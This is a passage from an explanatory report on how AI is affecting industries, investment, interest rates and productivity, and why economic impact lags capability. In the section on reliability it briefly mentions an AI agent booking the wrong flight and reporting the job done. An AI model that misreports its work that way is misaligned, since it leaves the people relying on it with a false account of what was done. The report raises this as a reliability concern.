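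Software companies could lose revenue without programmers losing work overall, because a firm that cancels a subscription may pay someone to build and maintain a replacement. But young programmers do seem to be losing out. The ADP payroll study found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, including software development, while Wyonch reports that employment of more experienced workers held steady. This may be because AI now writes the routine code that firms used to give beginners, and experienced staff review it, but payroll records don't show who does which task.

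### Customer support and translation

Customer support also provides quick feedback, since customers usually know whether an answer solved their problem. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, support agents worked 15 per cent faster, according to Brookings, so the same enquiries would take 13 per cent fewer hours. An employer could use the time to cut staff, shorten queues or handle enquiries it used to discourage, and we can't predict which from the speed gain alone.

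Firms can safely hand over less of this work when mistakes are more serious. A wrong answer about resetting a password wastes a few minutes, but a wrong answer about an insurance claim could cost thousands of dollars. Firms therefore have good reason to automate password enquiries and keep people for insurance claims.

Translation divides in a similar way. A traveller can put up with errors in a menu, but a drug maker needs every dose to be right in a language that its staff may not read, so it still has to pay someone to check. AI should therefore cut the price of routine translation well before it replaces specialists in medicine or law. Even translators who keep their jobs could lose income if agencies pay less for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch.

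### Music

By October 2026, the streaming service Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). That was up from 30,000 a day in September 2025 (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*). Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85 per cent of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning the plays were faked, usually to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, genuine listening to AI music could be as little as 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of all streams.

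AI songs seem to have added to other music rather than replaced it. In January 2026, Deezer received about 60,000 AI tracks a day, 39 per cent of the total, which implies about 94,000 other tracks. In April it received 75,000, or 44 per cent, which implies about 95,000 others. (The others may include songs that musicians made partly with AI, because Deezer counts only fully generated ones.)

Poor sound quality probably isn't why so few people listen to AI music. In a survey Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97 per cent of 9,000 people failed to tell AI music from human music in a blind test of three songs. But 45 per cent of streaming users said they would like to filter AI music out. Deezer also keeps AI songs out of its recommendations and playlists, which must lower their share of streams. Its data therefore can't show whether listeners would accept AI music if they came across it more often.

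Musicians on Deezer have probably lost little revenue so far. Streaming services generally divide royalties according to plays, so a song that nobody plays takes no money from other musicians, and Deezer excludes the fraudulent plays it detects. Wendel cites a much gloomier forecast by CISAC, an international body that represents creators, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that nearly a quarter of creators' revenues, up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. CISAC is an interested party, however, and Deezer, which sells its detection technology, also took part in the study. The threat may be greater outside streaming. A company that needs background music for an advert often doesn't care who wrote it, and losses of that kind of work would not appear in Deezer's figures.

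### Medicine

AI can already outperform doctors on some tests of diagnostic skill, but there is little evidence yet that this helps patients. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts with limited information about a simulated patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the answers come in. It correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references, and 22 per cent without them.

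Those cases favour the system in one respect, because they are unusually hard and the physicians were generalists, who would often refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft did not compare MAI-DxO with teams of specialists. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, which are a better guide to ordinary practice, MAI-DxO still led by 80 per cent to 47. Microsoft announced the results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), though the study tested only diagnosis.

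A simulated patient also can't get better or worse because of the diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The company has not given a start date. Google is already trying its AMIE system in real consultations, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *L’AI di Microsoft supera i medici nei test. Quanto manca alla corsia?* (2026). Even if the systems agree with doctors, researchers will have to follow patients through treatment to find out whether they benefit.

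Hospitals have good reasons to wait for that evidence. A missed cancer can kill, and the correct diagnosis may take weeks to become clear. The law generally reserves diagnosis for licensed professionals, and someone has to be liable for mistakes. Doctors can use AI sooner for less risky work, such as drafting notes, or for second opinions. These could make care more accurate without making it cheaper or reducing the number of doctors, at least while a doctor still has to examine every patient. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81 per cent at less than half the estimated cost of comparable systems, but nobody has yet measured savings in a hospital.

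### Scientific research

Scientists use AI more than people in most other occupations, but in many fields it does little to speed up experiments. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

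Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI raises the number worth testing from ten to fifteen. The backlog grows by five a month, while the number of results stays at ten. AI can still help by picking out the ten most promising ideas, but counting ideas or hours saved will overstate how much faster science is moving.

In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu tells Hall that 46 per cent of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. The amount of checking also differs between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but someone has to make a protein and test it in a living system to confirm what it does.

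The seven-hour figure may be too high. Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. The scientists may also have misjudged how much AI helped them, since software developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about this. Several of the study's researchers work at Google, which sells AI.

Records of what scientists ask AI to do are more direct evidence. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use, so AI can save many hours without anyone running an experiment sooner. Scientists also asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Their nearly unanimous belief that AI will speed up discovery is weak evidence that it will, because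 OpenAI produced the study and sampled people who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

Agents are starting to take over longer stretches of digital work, including literature searches, database queries and analyses. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, the computational biologist Natasha Latysheva predicts that scientists will begin their day by reviewing what their agents did overnight, though she says agents are not yet fully reliable. Automating the laboratory is harder. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that robots can handle some chemistry experiments but that work with animals is much more difficult, and automated laboratories can be very expensive.

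Faster research may also concentrate on fewer questions, which could mean more papers but fewer surprising findings. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI helps individual scientists gain influence while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics. The study predates today's agents, but the scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed also reported a shift towards safer questions.

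### Finance, manufacturing and construction

Finance has many regulators but still uses AI more than most industries, probably because banks and insurers do a lot of internal work with text and data. An analyst can use AI to summarise a contract or write a spreadsheet formula, then check the result before anyone acts on it. Letting AI decide loan applications is riskier, because the bank may have to justify refusals and could face claims of discrimination. Brookings notes that firms often hesitate to expand their use of AI where mistakes carry legal, safety or reputational risks. A bank may therefore use AI every day while its customers see the same products at the same prices.

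Manufacturers have long automated, but often with technology other than AI. In Britain in 2023, large service firms were the most likely to adopt AI, while large manufacturers were the most likely to adopt robots. A language model can help design a part or plan a production line, but it can't weld without suitable machinery. Better AI could make robots more flexible, though factories would still have to buy and install them.

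The AI boom has affected construction mainly by raising demand for data centres. Wyonch reports that the 50 largest American contractors doubled their revenue within a year, and that skilled workers on data-centre projects earn 32 per cent more than those on other construction projects, though some of that premium may reflect longer hours or harder jobs. The extra income comes from building for AI companies and would have been much the same if no builder had used AI. Finished data centres also need few permanent staff.

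### What predicts early change?

Industries seem more likely to change early when their work is digital and easy to check, errors do little harm, few laws or licensing bodies stand in the way, and customers accept the product. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases above.

| Work | Digital? | Cheap to check? | Errors cost little? | Few legal gatekeepers? | Customers accept it? |
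|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding game code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, apart from copyright | Yes |
| Routine customer support | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Music | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly, apart from copyright | Partly |
| Internal work in finance | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Customers seldom see it |
| Laboratory science | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes, for digital tasks |
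| Medical diagnosis | Partly | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Building a house | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

Game code and diagnosis fit the pattern well, but music fits it only in how much is produced. AI songs multiplied because making and checking one costs almost nothing, but listeners have no more time than before, and music services choose what to recommend. Cheap production is therefore a poor guide to whether established musicians will lose revenue.

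Judging by finance, regulation limits some uses of AI much more than others. Rules about who may approve a loan don't stop staff from using AI to prepare the paperwork. The same could happen in medicine, where AI might be used heavily for notes but little for independent diagnosis. Construction is a different kind of exception, because AI raised its revenue by increasing demand for buildings. None of the five features would predict this.

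These features also can't make up for a model that isn't good enough. Software had nearly all of them in early 2025, yet AI slowed down the experienced developers in METR's first trial. By late 2025 it probably no longer slowed developers down, even though the work was no more digital or easier to test than before.

Firms in the same industry also change at different speeds. Brookings reports that British firms in the top tenth for management practices were far more likely to adopt advanced technologies than those in the bottom tenth. An industry average can therefore hide a few firms that have already reorganised their work.

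Seven cases can't establish how much each feature matters, especially when the results are already known. Predictions about other work would be a fairer test. Bookkeeping, for instance, should change before auditing. Both rely on digital records, and software can check whether accounts balance, but an audit generally needs a qualified person to sign it and take responsibility if it is wrong.

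## What do investment and interest rates say about the timing?

Technology firms are investing as though revenue from AI will grow several-fold within a few years. Long-term interest rates give little sign that investors expect explosive growth, or human extinction, in the next few decades. Both groups could be right, because the investment could pay off if AI became a very large industry without causing explosive growth across the economy.

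Spending on data centres is a useful check on what people say about timing, because a company that builds too many can lose a lot of money, while making a forecast costs almost nothing. But spending only shows what executives expect, not whether they are right.

### What the technology firms are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle account for most spending on AI infrastructure. In June, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) put the five companies' total capital spending for 2026 at $755 billion, based on their filings and forecasts. By the end of October, five large technology companies were set to spend as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

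| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($ billion) | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755–828 | 1,090 |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4–2.6% | 3.4% |

The companies spend this money around the world, so the second row shows how large the spending is relative to American output, not what share of that output it makes up. For comparison, the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 per cent of GDP. The totals also include warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Wachter and Wachter treat the 2022 figure as the level before the AI boom, which leaves up to $673 billion of this year's spending for AI. No company has published a budget for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from signed contracts, leases and capacity targets.

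The same five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that Stanciuc describes in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026). About $1.3 trillion is for future leases and $1.9 trillion for other orders. Alphabet has committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. These commitments overlap with the annual budgets, so the two can't be added together, and some of the money isn't for data centres. Some of the leases run for 30 years, which makes the total less striking because that spending is spread over decades. But signing a long lease shows more confidence than setting an annual budget, which a company can cut if demand disappoints.

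Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, meaning they invest more cash than their businesses bring in. They can't keep doing so indefinitely without borrowing, selling shares or running down savings. Oracle, the first of the five to reach this point, expects positive cash flow again in 2028.

### Who feels the spending first

Builders, chip makers and power suppliers gain from this spending whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. The revenue of the largest American contractors has already doubled, as the section on industries described. According to Wachter and Wachter, Amazon is deploying more than a million Nvidia chips from 2026. It has also agreed to supply 2 gigawatts of capacity on its own Trainium chips to OpenAI and 5 to Anthropic. Running nonstop, the 7 gigawatts for these two customers would use about 61 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly 1.5 per cent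 of US consumption.

The effect on GDP is smaller than the spending, because GDP excludes imports. If a company spends $100 on servers and $70 of that pays for chips from Taiwan, American GDP rises by only $30. Estimates of AI investment's share of American growth in 2025 vary widely. Wyonch cites a calculation that categories related to AI investment made up 37 per cent of growth in the first nine months, but 14 per cent in the fourth quarter. Those categories include software and research that have little to do with AI, and Wyonch warns that much of the spending goes on imports. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment supplied 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth, of the 2.2 per cent growth over the year to the fourth quarter. Without it, companies' investment in equipment would have shrunk.

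A rough calculation for 2026 gives a similar figure. Capital spending is set to rise by up to $447 billion, about 1.5 per cent of GDP. If three-quarters of the increase takes place in the United States, the net contribution to growth is about 0.5 percentage points if half of that pays for imports, and less than 0.4 points if two-thirds does. Either would be a noticeable part of a normal year's growth, but the contribution would last only as long as spending kept rising. If the companies spent the same $828 billion in 2027, data centres would add almost nothing to that year's growth.

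### How much revenue would justify it?

The revenue needed depends on how long the equipment lasts, what return investors require and how much of each dollar of sales is left after running costs:

annual revenue needed = investment × *r* ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*)] ÷ *m*

*L* is the life of the equipment in years, *r* is the required return, and *m* is the share of revenue left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If investors want 10 per cent a year, equipment lasts six years on average, and half of revenue is left after running costs, the $673 billion has to earn about $155 billion a year for six years. That takes $310 billion a year in sales. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the required return still at 10 per cent.

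| Life of equipment | 40% of revenue left | 50% left | 60% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $530 billion | $420 billion | $350 billion |
| 6 years | $390 billion | $310 billion | $260 billion |
| 10 years | $270 billion | $220 billion | $180 billion |

The buildings will last for decades, but the chips could be obsolete in four or five years, so the top two rows seem more realistic than the bottom one. These figures cover only one year's investment. With the middle assumptions, AI spending from 2024 to 2026 needs about $450 billion a year in revenue. If the estimate for 2027 is right, that rises to about $870 billion.

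The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. That is about a ninth of $450 billion. The true gap is smaller, because other companies sell AI too, and Meta and Google can earn back some of their investment by using AI to sell more advertising. But adding up every company's AI revenue would count some money twice, since OpenAI pays cloud companies for computing power. Two flat months are too few to show that growth has stopped, and OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Still, the industry needs several times its present revenue, so many more flat months would be a serious problem.

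Yet even $450 billion is only about 1.4 per cent of American GDP, and AI companies have customers all over the world. The investment could therefore pay off without superintelligence, or even AGI.

Wachter and Wachter reach a bolder conclusion by asking what would make this much investment worthwhile. In their model, the ideal amount of capital rises in proportion to productivity, and the investment expected by 2027 makes sense only if AI companies become about 2.7 times as productive. That would add a total of 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030, which is all the investment itself supports. Their higher figures, up to 58 points, assume further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years.

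Even that assumes the companies are investing wisely. A company might build too much because falling behind a rival seems worse than wasting money, and if all five reason this way, they could all lose money. Stanciuc cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off. In October, shareholders' fears about the spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies.

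### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates offer a broader test, because they depend on what savers throughout the economy expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

*r* ≈ ρ + θ × *g*

ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting even if their income stays the same. *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person. θ measures how strongly people prefer smooth consumption to being poor now and rich later. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more.

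If ρ is 1 per cent and θ is 1, the real interest rate is 3 per cent when people expect growth of 2 per cent a year, and 11 per cent when they expect 10 per cent. With a θ of 2, the rates are 5 and 21 per cent. Expected extinction also raises rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. An extinction risk of 3 per cent a year adds about 3 percentage points.

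In the blog post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates still do not seem to reflect an expectation of transformative AI. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in them, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, compares today with the productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s and finds real rates lower than a similar boom would justify. If that is correct, bond investors do not expect productivity to grow even as fast as it did then.

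The formula treats growth as certain, but investors may see explosive growth as only a possibility. Suppose growth will be 2 per cent for ten years and may then jump to 10 per cent for the next twenty. With ρ at 1 per cent and θ at 1, the real interest rate on a 30-year bond depends on the chance of the jump as follows.

| Chance of the jump | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
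| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

The interest rate rises slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more likely, because a bond is worth most to people in the future where they stay relatively poor, and that future affects the price most. A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.3 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among everything else that moves interest rates, while the effect of a 50 per cent chance would be much easier to detect. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely, though they may still see a small chance of it.

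### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that long-term bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, fall after major AI model releases. If investors learn from a new model that explosive growth is closer, those yields should rise. The study updates their 2025 paper *Pricing Transformative AI* and covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. Yields on American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds, which are real interest rates, fell too.

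To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they found that chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 per cent of the time over the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time over 30 days either side. They also split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner.

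AI news probably moves the bond market, but in the opposite direction from what the simple formula predicts. Taken literally, the study's basic model implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction, by about 0.1 points. On the first reading, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when companies were rushing to invest.

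Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI. One is that the gains go mainly to shareholders, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose out. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) provides some support for this. It found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download, whose benefits might spread more widely.

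Another explanation, from Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if markets took full account of it, so a tiny rise in expected growth would be enough to explain the small falls around AI releases. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against an American default, which one might expect to fall if the debt had become safer.

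A second test, Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (August 2026), studied the longer-term trend in the natural rate, the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. The natural rate has risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, and some economists credit AI. But when Christensen and Rudebusch added up its changes in the three days around each AI release, they found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, too early for AI to be a likely cause. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained. The study uses nearly the same AI releases as Andrews and Farboodi's, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

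Neither study includes any release from 2026, so they can't show how bond investors reacted to this year's mathematical proofs or to the evidence in November that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

### Why markets might be wrong, or hard to read

Markets might be slow to react. The people most convinced that superintelligence is near have little money compared with the pension funds, banks and governments that hold most bonds, so the investors who set prices may doubt it or may never have considered it. Betting against those investors is also unattractive. Someone who expects rates to jump can borrow now at a fixed rate or bet that bond prices will fall, but could lose money for years if the jump comes late. Any winnings would be useless if AI causes extinction and would matter less if it makes everyone rich. People who correctly expect superintelligence soon might therefore not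 move prices much.

Uncertainty can also keep rates low, because people save more when they are unsure of their future income. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-term growth averages about 7 per cent a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point because so much is uncertain. The simple formula with a θ of 1 would give a rise of about 5 points if growth went from 2 to 7 per cent. If Wachter and Wachter's model is roughly right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence about timing than Chow and colleagues thought.

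Economists also disagree about the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mostly produces new goods, such as cures for diseases, people might save more to afford them later. An earlier post, *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), notes that real rates have tended to fall over centuries, despite periods of high productivity. By contrast, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) argues that people would compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrived, which could raise interest rates well before any breakthrough.

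Central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise the natural rate of interest by increasing investment and reducing saving. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates.

Share prices are an even less reliable guide to growth. A chip maker's shares can rise sharply because investors expect it to earn more, even if its customers earn less and the economy grows no faster. Similarly, a law firm that spends $1 million on AI instead of junior lawyers moves income to the AI company without necessarily producing more legal work. Shares also did not respond consistently to AI news in Andrews and Farboodi's study, where neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor Nvidia showed a lasting change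 around the releases.

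## Why does economic impact lag behind capability?

Firms usually have to reorganise their work before a new technology makes them more productive, and that takes much longer than buying it. American productivity growth picked up thirty to forty years after electric motors reached factories, and about fifteen years after the personal computer went on sale. AI has spread faster than either, but most users apply it to only a small part of their work. Tests of AI capability also leave out much of what makes a job hard, so part of the apparent delay comes from capabilities AI still lacks.

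### Tests are tidier than jobs

A benchmark question usually contains everything a model needs to answer it, and someone can mark the answer right or wrong. Most jobs are messier. An insurance clerk has to notice which documents are missing, call a customer who remembers the accident differently, and decide when a claim is odd enough to pass to a manager. A high score on written insurance cases is weak evidence that a model could do any of these tasks.

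Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, which arises when a test measures something accurately but doesn't measure what people want to know. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI benchmarks have this weakness. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 Asterisk essay written with three *AI 2027* authors, they say a model could beat people at SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and still be unable to replace software engineers. Those three agree that there is a gap but think it is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

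Scores can also rise for reasons that don't help users. Sarma and colleagues report evidence that questions from widely used tests have ended up in models' training data. Where this makes a model's scores overstate its ability, reorganising a firm won't help, because the model can't yet do the job.

### Mistakes and the cost of checking

A model can do well on average and still fail in ways no competent person would. Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all said they would not be very surprised if AI at the end of 2029 still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A competent travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure time, but would not book a flight to London by mistake and report the job done. Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind,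 according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

Unreliable work needs checking, which can use up most of the time AI saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it at once and gets nine drafts in ten right. Someone checks every draft and rewrites the bad ones from scratch, so the average time per report is:

minutes per report = checking time + 0.1 × 60

If checking a draft takes 15 minutes, the average task takes 21 minutes and the firm saves 65 per cent of the time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average rises to 51 minutes and the saving falls to 15 per cent. A far better model, right 99 times in 100, would raise that saving to only 24 per cent, because someone would still spend 45 minutes checking every draft.

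The large saving comes when the firm can stop checking, which makes sense once:

error rate × cost of a missed error < cost of a check

If checking a piece of AI work costs $50 and a missed error costs $5,000, a firm can stop checking when the error rate falls below 1 per cent. If a missed error costs $500,000, the rate has to fall below 0.01 per cent. AI could therefore improve for years with little effect on an office, then change it quickly once errors became rare enough.

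Some errors appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's self-driving cars, which crowded into a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another. Developers could hardly have thought to test for that, so they had to learn from it once the cars were in use.

### Rules, resistance and running costs

Someone also has to turn a capable model into a product and persuade firms to buy it. In an example from Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, one company builds a better language model, another uses it to improve a legal research tool, and law firms then have to adopt the tool in large numbers. Each firm may need to connect the tool to its records, satisfy its security staff and wait for an old contract to run out.

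Laws can preserve work that AI could do, for example by requiring a qualified person to sign an audit. A firm that must pay for AI's mistakes also has good reason to keep a person involved. Some of this delay is deliberate. *AI 2027* predicts much faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but both sides agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems.

Staff can also slow adoption. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,400 office workers in which 29 per cent admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Of those, 30 per cent said they didn't want AI to take their job. The two firms behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption, and their sample looks unusual. In it, 69 per cent of executives said their companies were already making AI-related layoffs, whereas nearly all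 the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect on employment. In a survey by the software company WalkMe, more than 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past month and done the work by hand. Some of them may fear for their jobs, but others may have found that the tools took more effort than they saved.

Agents can also cost too much to run. OpenAI's heaviest users had passed $7,000 a day by the end of August. At that rate, one person's agents would cost $1.75 million over 250 working days. An AI company may find this worthwhile, but few other firms have employees whose faster work would justify it. Lighter use costs far less, and the price of a given task should fall. If software efficiency triples each year and prices follow, a job that costs $100 today will cost about $11 in two years.

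Electricity may limit total AI use for longer. Sytsma cites a forecast that data centres' demand for power will more than double by 2030, to as much as Japan uses today. Power stations and transmission lines take years to build, partly because of regulation.

### Electric motors and computers

A steam-powered factory typically ran all its machines from one large engine through shafts and belts, so each machine had to stand where a shaft could reach it. When electric motors arrived in the 1880s and 1890s, most early adopters replaced the steam engine but left everything else where it was, and they gained little. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David argued that the large gains came only when factories redesigned their layout around electric power. Once machines no longer depended on a central engine, owners could arrange them in the order of the work, which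 made assembly lines practical. Productivity growth picked up in the 1920s.

David was writing about electricity because computers seemed to be repeating its history. Businesses had invested heavily in them throughout the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity grew slowly. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains finally appeared in the late 1990s. According to the Economic Innovation Group, American labour productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice its pace in the 2010s. Most economists now credit the boom largely to information technology.

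These histories show that a technology can take a long time to affect the economy and still have a large effect. They are a poor guide to how long AI will take, because economists chose both cases knowing that the technology had succeeded, and two cases can't establish a normal delay. The length of the delay also depends on when one starts counting. For computers, it was about fifteen years counting from the PC in 1981, but at least twenty counting from the early 1970s, when businesses were buying computers.

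### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out how this kind of reorganisation distorts productivity figures. Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each produce $100,000 of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI. In the third year they return to it, and the new procedures make everyone 15 per cent more productive.

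| Year | Staff redesigning procedures | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 10 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $10.0 million |
| 3 | 0 | $11.5 million | $115,000 | $11.5 million |

Measured productivity drops by 10 per cent in the first year, although nobody has become less efficient. The ten staff are creating something of lasting value that isn't included in the statistics. The last column includes it at its cost of $1 million a year. The dip is partly real, because customers do get less from the firm in those two years.

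In the third year, measured productivity jumps by 28 per cent, which leaves it only 15 per cent above where it started. Even 15 per cent overstates the gain in total factor productivity, because the new procedures are a form of capital that cost $2 million and nobody counts them as an input. If that capital has to earn 25 per cent a year to cover its cost and eventual replacement, $500,000 of the extra $1.5 million is a return on the investment, and the true gain in efficiency is 10 per cent.

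Syverson writes that for earlier technologies, productivity could be understated for well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10 per cent. So slow measured growth doesn't show that AI is having no effect. But this makes the J-curve too easy to invoke, because growth is also slow when a technology never raises productivity.

Firms' spending on reorganisation is a better test. Lichtenberg reports that an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible investment in 2026, about 0.9 per cent of American GDP. If this investment is worth what it cost and statisticians miss all of it, they are understating this year's output by about that much. That would matter for explaining a small change in productivity growth, but it would be too little to hide an economic transformation.

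### If AI follows the PC

In July 2026, Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs estimated the timing of the PC's effects by comparing industries. Investment in information and communications technology slightly lowered productivity for the first four years. Gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981, the productivity gains from AI would begin around 2030 and peak around 2034.

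Those dates depend on the starting point. Counting from 2026, when agents became capable of much longer tasks, would move them to 2034 and 2038. The PC's effect also took longer to show in the whole economy than in individual industries. The national figures didn't clearly improve for about 15 years, which would correspond to 2037 when counting from 2022. Goldman still expects AI to raise productivity growth meaningfully over the next decade.

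Peng found three reasons why the PC was slow to affect the economy. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Many uses, especially the internet, became valuable only once enough people had joined. The biggest obstacle was reorganisation. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working. Spending on reorganisation didn't rise much until the mid-1990s.

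Only the last of these clearly applies to AI. Customers can rent AI by the task instead of buying the hardware, and a law firm's AI tool is useful whether or not other firms have one. These differences are a good reason to expect a shorter delay than the PC's.

Firms seem to be reorganising more slowly than they did in the 1990s, while spending on hardware is rising faster. This year's $280 billion of intangible investment is about 40 cents for each dollar of the $673 billion that large technology firms may spend on AI infrastructure. The comparison is loose, because those firms serve customers around the world and are building for future demand. Still, the ratio would have to rise about fourfold to match the PC's. Firms may also be waiting on purpose, because a company that spends a year redesigning its work around one model could find that the next model makes half the design unnecessary.

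### Does faster adoption mean a shorter delay?

Generative AI has spread faster than the PC or the internet did. People already had the devices and internet connections they needed, so trying it cost them almost nothing.

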